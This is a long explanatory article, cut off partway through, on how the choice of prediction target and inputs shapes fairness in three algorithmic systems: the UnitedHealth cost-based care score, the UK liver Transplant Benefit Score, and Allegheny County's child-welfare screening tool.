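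The model can predict lower costs for Black patients without using race as an input. Claims that show few specialist visits one year suggest low costs the next, and Black patients were more likely to have claims like that.

### Why the usual tests would have missed it

An auditor who checked the predictions against actual spending would have found little wrong. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059, a gap of about 4 per cent. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic conditions than White patients.

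Testing with paired inputs would have found nothing, because race was not an input that an auditor could change. Comparing selection rates would have been misleading, because the score appeared to favour Black patients, who made up 11.9 per cent of the sample but 17.7 per cent of those above the 97th percentile. But they were sicker on average, with 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2, and a score that ranked people by illness would have selected still more of them.

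The researchers found the problem because they could compare the scores with measures other than cost. They linked each patient's score and insurance claims to diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs from the hospital's electronic records. They also had data on patients' race, which the developers had excluded from the model, and they knew what the model was trained to predict. They didn't need the model's internal parameters for any of these comparisons. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others.

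The audit was also independent. The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could report. They then sent their results to the company, which confirmed them by repeating the analysis on its own records of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. So the company had data that could reveal the disparity, but apparently had not made the comparison before.

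### What the 46.5 per cent describes

The study's most quoted result is that removing the disparity would raise "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help" from 17.7 to 46.5. This wording, from the abstract, is easy to misread. The figures are the Black share of everyone above the 97th percentile, not the share of Black patients who got help. Many people above that line never joined the programme. Only 1.3 per cent of observations in the sample ended in enrolment, and 19.2 per cent of the people enrolled were Black.

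The higher figure comes from a simulation. The researchers compared the White patient just above the threshold with the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. By then, 46.5 per cent of the selected group was Black.

The 46.5 per cent figure measures how big the disparity was, and a hospital should not expect the same result from a better model. The swaps use the conditions that patients turned out to have in the year the score was meant to predict, which nobody knows when choosing whom to enrol. They also go in only one direction, so a very sick White patient below the threshold stays there. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) makes the common mistake of attributing the 46.5 per cent to replacing cost with a closer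 measure of need.

The figure may also depend on the details. Mullainathan's undated slides, *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, describe the same kind of swap but give a rise from 17.7 to 36.1 per cent. They also put the gap in chronic illness at 28 per cent instead of 26.3, so they may well use another version of the data.

### What happened when the researchers changed the target

In a separate experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues did change the target. They trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. All three left out race.

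The table covers the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. The middle columns give these patients' share of all costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions.

| Model trained to predict | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
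| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to illness raised the Black share from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent. Each model was the best at predicting its own target, but none was very bad at predicting the others. A developer who looked only at the middle columns might think the choice of target mattered little.

The researchers then worked unpaid with the manufacturer on a fix. They kept the inputs and the training process but replaced future cost as the prediction target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. Under the original score, Black patients in the company's national data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new target cut this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This was a test result, and the release of an improved product was left to a later round of development.

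Optum, the UnitedHealth business that developed the software, accepted the numbers but called the conclusion "misleading". In a news report stored in the AI Incident Database, it said that the cost model was only one element in choosing patients and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. The study offers some evidence that doctors did little to correct the score, as research on automation bias might suggest. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, while keeping each band's actual enrolment rate, 18.3 per cent of those enrolled would have been Black. The actual figure was 19.2 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's own test. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the figure to 26.9 per cent.

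### Is illness the right target?

Counting chronic conditions also involves value judgements, because an underactive thyroid counts as much as heart failure. The count misses conditions that no doctor has diagnosed. Milliman, an actuarial firm that tested its own risk scores for racial bias in 2020, notes that the conditions of people who struggle to get care may never appear in their claims. A count of diagnoses could therefore understate how ill Black patients are, which is one reason the laboratory results matter.

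The programme is for people whom extra care would help. The health systems assume that these are the people with the greatest needs, but that may be wrong for someone whose disease no nurse can slow. Better records would not solve this problem. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues that even a model trained on actual severity of illness can predict the wrong thing, because a decision-maker may want to know how ill the patient would be in other circumstances, which no record contains.

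Developers who have only a poor target to train on may do better with fewer inputs. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) returned to this case and trained simple and complex models to predict future cost, then tested whether they could identify patients with at least three chronic diseases in the following year. It concludes that leaving out some predictors can make such a model both more accurate about need and fairer. A plausible reason is that inputs such as last year's spending partly measure how easily a patient gets care.

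This qualifies the advice in Obermeyer and others' *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes. They hold that a model with a biased target will be biased whichever inputs it has, so developers should concentrate on the target. In their experience, wrong targets are far more common than models that predict the right target but do so poorly for some groups. The advice seems sound where a better target is available, as it was here.

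The choice of what to predict matters in other systems too. Obermeyer and colleagues mention police software that predicts recorded crime, which depends partly on where officers look. Other developers have chosen to predict a child-welfare agency's own actions, or to count the benefit of a liver transplant over only five years.

### Was cost a mistake?

UnitedHealth responded to the study by saying that its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", the Star Tribune reported. This is true, and it raises the question of whether an insurer or a hospital may simply want to save money. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that some developers use cost as a stand-in for need, while others predict cost in order to reduce it.

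A reasonable argument for the second aim is that money saved on one patient can pay for another's treatment, and the patients with the largest bills might offer the largest savings. Obermeyer and colleagues call predicting cost a reasonable choice, since the programme was partly meant to cut spending and the choice was standard across the industry. But they also say the score's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, which is hard to reconcile with UnitedHealth's defence.

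Total cost is also a doubtful target for someone who cares only about the budget. The researchers cite evidence that care management does not reduce costs overall. It mainly prevents the crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A developer who wanted savings should therefore have predicted avoidable cost, and in the experiment that change alone raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1 to 21.0 per cent. Predicting illness added another 5.7 percentage points. By this rough estimate, a little over half of the difference came from choosing a target that suited neither saving money nor treating the sickest, and the rest came from a real conflict between those two aims.

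The score's aim affects what the audit proved. If the aim was to find the sickest patients, the score was failing, and even its owner had reason to fix it. If the aim was to cut spending, the audit showed that this way of saving money put Black patients at a disadvantage, but not that anyone had made an error. Somebody would still have to decide whether the savings justified the disadvantage. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) separates the two questions formally by giving the policymaker the objective of social welfare and the algorithm's designer a private objective.

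New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, the day the study was published, and told it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. According to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, the letter called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not".

### Targets and rules since 2019

The study describes software and patients from more than a decade ago, so it does not measure the scores hospitals use now. But its lesson about targets has become standard. A 2022 checklist for auditors, *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, asks whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. In July 2026, *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warned that proxy outcomes may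 capture access to care instead of disease.

Researchers have also tried to do this check with less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) presents AEquity, a method that compares how well a model can learn each candidate target for different groups, though people must still propose the candidates. Its developers tested it on the choice between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions, and report that 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased of the three.

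American federal rules have moved the other way. Hospitals generally buy records software that meets a federal certification standard, and an earlier rule, HTI-1, required certified developers to support "model cards", standard descriptions of predictive tools. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that a new rule, HTI-5, abolishes that requirement and related documentation and annual review requirements. The government estimates that the rule as a whole will save more than $1.5 billion in regulatory costs.

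According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, part of the official reasoning was that developers had reported little engagement from clinical users. That is believable, but hospital purchasing teams and outside auditors have more use than busy doctors for a document that describes how a tool works. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, with some parts following on 1 January 2027. Developers may still have duties under customer contracts, medical-device rules and discrimination law.

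KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule from the US health department that ends the use of disparate impact under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, whatever its purpose. The evidence against the risk score showed disparate impact, since race was not an input and the study did not allege intent. An auditor who found the same disparity today could not rely on that federal standard, though state law might still apply.

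### Auditing who set the objective

Ragnedda and Ruiu take the case as a reason to widen audits. They argue that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen its objective can certify an unequal policy, even if the auditors don't intend it. They call this risk "bias laundering", in which a political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target, passes compliance tests, and is then presented to the public with an auditor's approval.

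Ragnedda and Ruiu's remedy is a "power test" with four questions: who defined the problem, who controls the system, who receives the benefits and bears the errors, and who can contest the decision. To answer the first, auditors would find out who selected the objective, what alternatives those people considered and why they chose any proxies. Ragnedda and Ruiu would add the test to existing impact assessments and purchasing reviews instead of creating a new regulator. They also want affected communities to influence objectives before a system goes into use, and note that the European Union's AI Act only encourages such participation "where appropriate".

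This would expose choices that accuracy tests don't examine. It might not have been enough here, however, because the use of cost was already public. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. If asked why they had chosen cost, the developers would have given a respectable answer about savings and good data. But nobody had published how much sicker Black patients were than white patients with the same score.

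Auditors should therefore ask about the alternative targets and also retrain the model on them. A hospital is well placed to require this before it buys a score, because it holds the health records needed for the comparison. It would still have to choose a target. The number of places is fixed, so giving one to a sicker patient takes it from someone else, who may also be ill. Patients could reasonably disagree about how much weight to give to illness, likely benefit and cost.

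## Liver allocation in the United Kingdom and the choice of what to maximise

UnitedHealth and its critics could disagree about whether its score should save money or find the sickest patients. Nearly everyone agrees that the aim of allocating donated livers is to save lives, but someone still has to decide how to compare one patient's extra years with another's, and how far into the future to count them.

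The UK has too few donor livers for everyone who needs one. Of 1,029 people who joined the non-urgent waiting list in 2014–15, about three-quarters had a transplant within two years, and about a fifth died or came off the list without one. These figures come from *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, slides that NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of organ donation, prepared for hospital staff before it changed the allocation rules in March 2018.

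Under the old rules, the local transplant centre got the first offer of a liver, and its doctors usually gave it to their sickest patient of the right size and blood group. Most centres measured sickness with UKELD, a formula based on a few blood tests. Under the National Liver Offering Scheme, staff use a statistical model to predict how much patients across the country would gain from the liver, then offer it to the named patient with the largest predicted gain.

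### How the score works

The model's estimate is called the Transplant Benefit Score. For each suitable patient, a computer estimates two survival curves, which give the share of similar patients who would still be alive at each later date. One curve assumes that the patient receives this particular liver, and the other that she stays on the waiting list. The score is the area between them over five years:

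TBS = ∫₀⁵ S_T(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S_W(t) dt

Here S_T(t) is the probability of surviving t years with the transplant, and S_W(t) is the same probability without it. The area under a survival curve up to year five is the average time such patients live within those five years. The score is in days, so it cannot exceed about 1,826, the number of days in five years. A patient with 1,500 expected days after a transplant and 600 without one would score 900.

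The statisticians' methods paper, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, shows that "survival" has a special meaning here. On the waiting list, it is counted until a patient dies or doctors remove her because her condition has deteriorated. After a transplant, it is counted until she dies or the new liver fails, even if a second transplant then saves her. Both counts are capped at five years.

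The original score used 21 facts about the patient, such as age, blood results and the cause of the disease, and 7 about the donor. A working group later agreed to keep only factors that were statistically significant. The current policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), lists 16 for the patient and 6 for the donor.

Many patients receive livers by routes other than the score. It ranks only adults and larger children with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, and only for livers from donors who died by brain-stem criteria. Emergency patients are offered livers first. Each liver that reaches the ordinary list then has a 10 per cent chance, by random draw, of going to people with certain rarer conditions, whom the scheme ranks by waiting time. Transplant centres still choose who gets livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. NHS Blood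 and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 6,623 UK transplants between March 2018 and September 2025. Of these, 2,389, a little over a third, came from offers to patients ranked by the score.

### What the five-year limit does

In this invented example, doctors know exactly how long two patients will live. A woman of 30 will live 2.5 years without a transplant and 35 years with one. A man of 62 will live one year without a transplant and 12 years with one. The table shows how many extra years the score would count for each patient if it stopped counting at different points.

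| Years counted | Woman, 30 | Man, 62 | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 | 5 − 1 = 4 | Man |
| 10 | 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Man |
| 20 | 20 − 2.5 = 17.5 | 12 − 1 = 11 | Woman |
| No limit | 35 − 2.5 = 32.5 | 12 − 1 = 11 | Woman |

She would gain almost three times as many years as he would, but the five-year score ranks him first. She would rank first only if the five-year limit were raised above 13.5 years, so doubling it to ten would not help her.

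The five-year limit removes her advantage, and she falls behind him because she can survive longer on the waiting list. If she too had only a year to live without a transplant, each would gain four of the five years and they would tie. Whether real younger patients lose out therefore also depends on their predicted survival without a transplant.

### Who noticed, and what they had to work with

A patient group saw the problem in 2015 from the proposal alone. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, reproduces the group's response. The group warned that a five-year cap would underestimate what younger patients stood to gain. It added that long waits deprived them of careers and families, and that they "have not yet had the chance to live their lives". The scheme started in 2018 with the cap in place.

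Narayanan and colleagues recount a Financial Times investigation, published in November 2023, that centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. She discovered by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it and could not override it, and she had no way to appeal. When she asked the health service to explain the score, she was repeatedly told that she wouldn't understand. She eventually found an online calculator, built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team, that showed how the score treated people her age. The calculator gave her a form of black-box access, which was enough to test her own case.

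Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant disputed this kind of claim, saying that over three financial years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score and another 285 through other routes. These figures show that some young people did get livers through the score, but not whether young people score as high as equally ill older people.

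Harrison and other clinicians examined that question in a modelling study published in The Lancet Healthy Longevity in 2024. They started with 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough for the waiting list. The researchers combined the records with synthetic data, calculated the score's predictions, and compared two age groups. The table gives the medians.

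| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The severity scores used in the United States and in Eurotransplant, a group of European countries that share organs, also showed no difference in illness between the age groups. Yet the older group's median benefit score was nearly twice as high. Some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60.

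### Why the model expects younger patients to survive longer

Almost all of the gap between the age groups comes from the waiting-list prediction. The medians differ by 598 days without a transplant and by only 26 days with one. Narayanan and colleagues explain that the second figure is so small because about 85 per cent of patients survive five years after a transplant, so nearly every group can expect about 4.5 years within the limit. The score therefore mostly measures need, despite its name.

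The post-transplant model is also poor at ranking patients. In the update NHS Blood and Transplant prepared in 2021, its concordance, a measure similar to the AUC, was about 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Most countries have traditionally ranked patients by urgency partly because survival after treatment is hard to predict, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*.

The age gap on the waiting list depends on the model's coefficients, the weights applied to each fact about a patient. For patients without cancer, the 2021 paper lists a hazard ratio of 0.87 for each year of age. On its own, this would mean the risk of dying falls by 13 per cent a year as patients get older. A term for age squared offsets this, but the paper prints its hazard ratio as 1.00, which looks like no effect.

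That rounding makes the effect of age impossible to work out from the table. If the model uses age in plain years, the ratio of a 60-year-old's death rate to that of an otherwise identical 30-year-old is 0.87³⁰ × r²⁷⁰⁰, where r is the second hazard ratio and 2,700 is the difference between 60² and 30². Both 1.0015 and 1.002 round to 1.00, but if r is 1.0015, the older patient's death rate is 12 per cent lower than the younger patient's, and if r is 1.002, it is more than three times as high.

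Older people probably die sooner than younger people with the same blood results, so some of the gap is likely to be real. But the waiting-list data have a known bias. Patients leave the data on the day they receive a transplant, often when they are sickest, so waiting looks safer than it is. The statisticians gave some patients more weight to correct for this, but weighting can only adjust for what the records contain. If surgeons before 2018 tended to give young patients transplants quickly when they got worse, few young people would have died waiting, and the model would overestimate how long they can survive without a transplant.

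A similar bias might explain a strange result in the updated model. For patients without cancer, being in hospital cut the predicted death rate on the waiting list by almost half. NHS Blood and Transplant began using the updated estimates in October 2022. In May 2023, after its advisers discussed this result, it set the hospital factor to zero.

### The separate problem for cancer patients

The scheme also disadvantaged patients with liver cancer, for a reason unrelated to the five-year limit. As Narayanan and colleagues describe the finding, the model predicted that patients with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without it. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a 2023 letter to The Lancet by Attia, Rowe, Harrison and two others, brought the problem to wider attention. In the scheme's first three years,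 excluding a suspension during the pandemic, cancer patients rarely received a liver through the score.

The scheme used separate models for patients with and without cancer, and the problem would have been hard to spot by looking at either model alone. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. A reader who commented on their article cited a published reply, according to which young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns.

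The methods paper from NHS Blood and Transplant suggests another possible cause. Both models included the year in which a patient joined the list, so the statisticians had to assign new patients to one of the past years in the data. They chose the earliest year, which looks like a routine default. That was 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for those with it. In the non-cancer data, 2006 had the highest adjusted death rate of any year. In the cancer data, the rate in 2011 was about 2.6 times the rate in 2009, though with only 660 patients that estimate is very uncertain. The choice affected which group got livers, because it gave patients without cancer the highest predicted risk of death that any year in the data would have given them, and gave cancer patients a much lower one than 2011 would have.

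Staff monitoring the scheme had noticed the shortage of offers to cancer patients by November 2019, more than three years before the letter. A working group then studied the estimates, and the corrected score took effect in October 2022. Internal checks worked here, though slowly. Staff could find this problem because they were counting offers by type of disease.

### The case for the score

Before choosing the score, NHS Blood and Transplant's advisers compared it with other rules by simulating how each would have allocated the livers from 629 donors in 2013. That year, 1,287 patients were on the waiting list or joined it. The results are in the organisation's slides.

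| Rule | Died or removed as too ill | Years of life, waiting and after transplant |
|---|---|---|
| The system then in use | 93 | 4,581 |
| Shortest survival without a transplant | 48 | 5,187 |
| Longest survival after a transplant | 95 | 4,779 |
| Greatest benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

The advisers had been asked to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined. The benefit rule was best or joint best on both measures, but it prevented no more deaths than ranking by need and added only 1.4 per cent more years of life. This result fits the finding that the score mostly measures need.

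As NHS Blood and Transplant describes them, its later simulations could not have shown how the cap disadvantages younger patients. They estimated survival after a transplant with the same model, which stops at five years, so they left out the decades that a young person might gain.

Results since the launch also support the scheme. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years (p < 0.0001). Patients also survived longer after joining the list (p = 0.005), and survival after transplants did not worsen. Several of these researchers helped to develop the scheme, but their involvement is unlikely to have distorted the count of deaths.

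In their own study of age, the critics acknowledge another point in the new rule's favour. After 2018, livers moved from younger to older patients, and death rates became about equal across the age range. If older patients had previously been more likely to die waiting, the rule corrected an unfairness that few people had complained about.

The score's contribution to the improvement is harder to determine. The scheme introduced the score and replaced local lists with a national one on the same day, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the national list, or simply a better measure of need, explains the fall in deaths. The early gains have not lasted in every year. According to the October 2025 review by NHS Blood and Transplant, 6 to 12 per cent of patients under the scheme died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined, compared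 with 10 to 11 per cent before it. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

Critics must also accept that every other rule favours someone. Slides from SRTR, the American transplant registry, give an example with three patients:

| Patient | Years without a transplant | Years with a transplant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 4 |

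Patient 2 gets the liver under a rule based on urgency, patient 1 under one based on survival after the transplant, and patient 3 under one based on benefit. Eurotransplant has used an urgency score since 2006. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* points out that this score ignores survival after the transplant. Such a rule is simpler and does not favour older patients, but it could give the liver to patient 2 for only one extra year of life. Some people are uncomfortable with basing treatment on predicted outcomes at all, and *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* says the field has yet to agree on whether benefit should count.

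There is also a practical argument for putting the invented man of 62 first. Without a transplant he will die within a year, while the woman of 30 can wait for another liver, so this order could save both. The argument depends on her turn coming. If new patients with higher scores keep joining the list, she may become too ill for a transplant while she waits.

### Was five years a value judgement or a limit of the data?

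The developers said they stopped at five years because data for that length of follow-up "were readily available", as Narayanan and colleagues quote, while data for longer follow-up were not. This was reasonable at the time, because the first post-transplant model used data drawn in 2014 on operations from 2006 to 2012, and many of the patients had not yet reached their fifth year.

Despite the missing data, the developers could have estimated the value of the later years instead of setting it to zero. The working group later did this for another gap. Few people are still waiting for a liver after two years, so there is little data on survival on the list between years two and five. The group filled that gap with a curve based on other registries and on what seemed clinically realistic. An estimate for years six to twenty would be less certain, but zero is also an estimate, and it is much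 too low for most 30-year-olds.

The practical reason has also weakened. When the statisticians drew new post-transplant data in April 2021, some patients had received their livers 15 years earlier. The working group ran 14 simulations for that update, varying the patient groups, reference years and sets of factors, but kept the five-year limit in all of them. The main results it planned to compare were deaths by type of disease, offers to cancer patients and total years of life, but not age.

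The limit began as a response to the data available, but it always involved a judgement about whose future counts. After the patient group's warning in 2015, the scheme's designers had less excuse for overlooking that judgement.

Someone who thinks a man of 62 has the same claim to rescue as a woman of 30 could defend a short limit on principle, because he would nearly always lose to her if the score counted all her remaining decades. Counting only five years comes closer to treating each of them as one life to save. The patient group disagreed, holding that a death at 30 is a greater loss. Survival data cannot settle that disagreement. But the Edinburgh figures should trouble even supporters of equal claims, because in their view equally ill patients ought to score about the same.

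Longer follow-up could show how much the time limit matters. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* estimates the average gain from a transplant over a longer period at 4.93 years for people aged 18 to 29, 6.43 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.30 for those aged 50 to 69, and 3.67 for those aged 70 or over. These averages also stop at a cut-off, and patients who received transplants may have differed from those who didn't. Still, they suggest that a longer limit would help people in their thirties and forties more than the youngest adults.

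Narayanan and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the age gap: collect better data, adjust the ranking until the ages of recipients match what society thinks fair, or remove age from the score. They like removing age least, though it is the easiest option to explain. If older patients really do die sooner, ignoring their age would mean that more of them die waiting. An advantage of adjusting the ranking is that somebody must state openly what mix of ages is fair.

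### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant later began a formal review of the scheme and asked patients for their views. In April 2025, seven patient organisations sent a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), which 103 people signed within a week. The organisations accepted that fewer people were dying on the list, but asked the reviewers to reconsider the weight given to age and to count more of the years after the fifth, since more data now existed. They also wanted independent experts to check the calculation, and the consultation results to be published.

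The organisations' other main request was that the scheme take quality of life into account, though they accepted that it is hard to compare across diseases. Whatever its time limit, the score counts a day of constant itching or exhaustion on the waiting list as equal to a day of good health. One patient, who had a transplant at 39 after waiting more than three years, described being too ill to work or do anything except nap on the sofa. Narayanan and colleagues warn that adjusting for quality of life can give disabled people lower priority.

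The allocation policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 still ranks patients by the Transplant Benefit Score, which still uses age as an input. Late that year, statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant said they were still helping to "evaluate and implement any required changes arising from the formal review".

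## Child-welfare screening and the choice of inputs and scores

Outside auditors of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania changed the developers' choices one at a time and measured how each change affected the results for families. By contrast, the statisticians who updated the liver score never tested a different time limit.

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Researchers led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built it for the county's Department of Human Services (DHS).

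### From a phone call to a label

A report usually starts with a call from a teacher, relative or neighbour. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse. For other reports, mostly of neglect, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to investigate, and they use the tool only for that decision. These other reports made up 85 per cent of those analysed in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

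The tool predicts whether a court will order a child's removal from home within two years. The county cannot observe most abuse and neglect directly, so the developers chose to predict what the agency and the courts would do about it. The first version also predicted whether anyone would report the family again, according to *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019). The developers dropped that target partly because a custody dispute can produce many calls, and partly because Black children are most over-represented at the reporting stage.

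For the second version, the developers offered the training procedure 451 variables about the child, the family and the people accused, and it kept 126. They came from birth, child-welfare, jail, juvenile-probation and behavioural-health records, among others. The tool turns them into what the screener sees in three steps:

1. The model estimates a probability of removal for each child on the report.
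2. The software converts the probability into a score from 1 to 20. The developers set the cut-offs so that each score covers 5 per cent of past records, which means that a 20 puts a child in the top 5 per cent.
3. The software takes the highest score among the children and shows the screener either that number or a label for the whole household.

Under the rules that Allegheny County DHS (2024) describes, a household gets the "high-risk" label if any child scores 18 or more and at least one child is under 16. The screener then sees no numeric score, and the software selects an investigation by default, though a supervisor can override this. The "low-risk" label, for which the default is not to investigate, requires every score to be 12 or lower and every child to be at least 7. The county has changed these cut-offs over time, and the low-risk label at first required scores of 10 or lower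 and children of at least 12.

In the developers' tests, about 55 per cent of children with a score of 20 were placed outside their homes within two years, so the score does not mean that placement is nearly certain. Taking the highest score among a report's children also makes high scores more common. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15 per cent of children. If siblings' scores were independent, the chance that at least one of n children reached 18 would be 1 − 0.85ⁿ, which is 15 per cent for one child, 39 per cent for three and 56 per cent for five. The real increase is smaller because siblings share parents and therefore many inputs. Even so, the label covered 24 per cent of reports in the developers' figures.

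### What the auditors had and what they did

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), whose statisticians have worked for truth commissions and war-crimes tribunals, published their audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, in 2023. The county gave them anonymised records of reports made between 2010 and 2014, with roughly 800 variables. It also supplied the input weights for the model's first two versions and for the update in use in July 2021, which the auditors call V2.1. They also had three months of live data for V2.1 and information about the weights and design of the third version, which had replaced V2.1 by the time they published.

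The auditors lacked the training data for the first and third versions, so nearly all their results concern V2.1. The county still gave them white-box access on request, which few public agencies do.

The auditors are not neutral about child welfare. They call it the "family regulation system", and in their conclusion they question whether anyone should use such tools at all. But anyone with the same records, including the county, could repeat their calculations.

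The auditors tested how the county reports scores by applying different reporting rules to each child's existing score. To test an input, they deleted it from the training data, retrained the model with the same procedure, and tested the new model on records that had not been used to train either model. These tests show which households would have received a different label, but not what screeners would then have done.

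### Three children and one score

The auditors give an invented family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The caller is worried about the youngest, whom the county lists as the alleged victim. The screener could see any of the following:

| What the tool reports | What the screener sees |
|---|---|
| A score for each child | 5, 10 and 18 |
| The alleged victim's score | 5 |
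| The highest score | 18 |
| A household label | "High risk", with no number |

The county uses the last of these for this family. The model's estimates are the same in all four rows, but in one the screener sees a 5, and in another the software displays an instruction to investigate unless a supervisor objects. If the eldest child had scored 17, the screener would have seen that score and decided for herself whether to investigate.

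County staff must assess every child on a report, a policy older than the tool, and the developers' documents describe the choice of which child to list as the victim as "somewhat arbitrary". These are fair reasons not to show only the listed victim's score. An investigator also visits the whole household, so one child in danger is reason enough to go. But this doesn't justify hiding the other scores, since showing all three would take almost no effort. A screener who sees "high risk" cannot tell that the score belongs to a 15-year-old, and perhaps reflects his own probation record, when the call was about a 5-year-old.

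The choice also affects racial groups differently. When each child keeps an individual score, similar shares of Black and non-Black families receive each score, except at 1 and 20. Under the household label, 33 per cent of Black households are labelled high risk, compared with 20 per cent of non-Black households. The auditors followed the county in counting a household as Black if anyone on the report is recorded as Black. Household size does not appear to explain the whole gap. Large households are more likely both to be counted as Black and to contain a high score, but Black households also had higher scores on average than non-Black households with the same number of children.

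The developers mostly measured the tool's accuracy on individual children, although screeners decide about households. The auditors tried six combinations of ways to assign scores and count removals, and the tool often looked best when measured the county's way. Its AUC has also varied for other reasons. The developers first reported an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78, then found that this was too high because siblings had been split between the training and test data. They reported 0.76 for the second version. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool by the same developers, cites an internal county figure of 0.72.

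### Inputs that barely improve the prediction

The county wanted screeners to use as much information as possible, so V2.1 included juvenile-probation records. In the audit data, 27 per cent of reports about Black households involved someone who had been on juvenile probation, compared with 9 per cent for other households. These records reflect decisions by police and courts as well as young people's behaviour.

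When the auditors dropped the probation data and retrained the model, its AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. Given 1,000 random pairs, each with one child who was later removed from home and one who was not, the retrained model would rank about two fewer pairs correctly. Among families with a probation history, the share labelled high risk would also have fallen by more than 10 per cent.

V2.1 used three facts from the behavioural-health data, which cover mental-health and addiction services: whether the child had any record, whether the alleged perpetrator had one, and how long ago a parent with a record had last used the services. The auditors found real people in the data who matched on every input except whether the alleged perpetrator had a record. Scores were 0 to 3 points higher for those with the record. A three-point difference can move a score from 15, where the screener decides, to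 18, where the default is to investigate.

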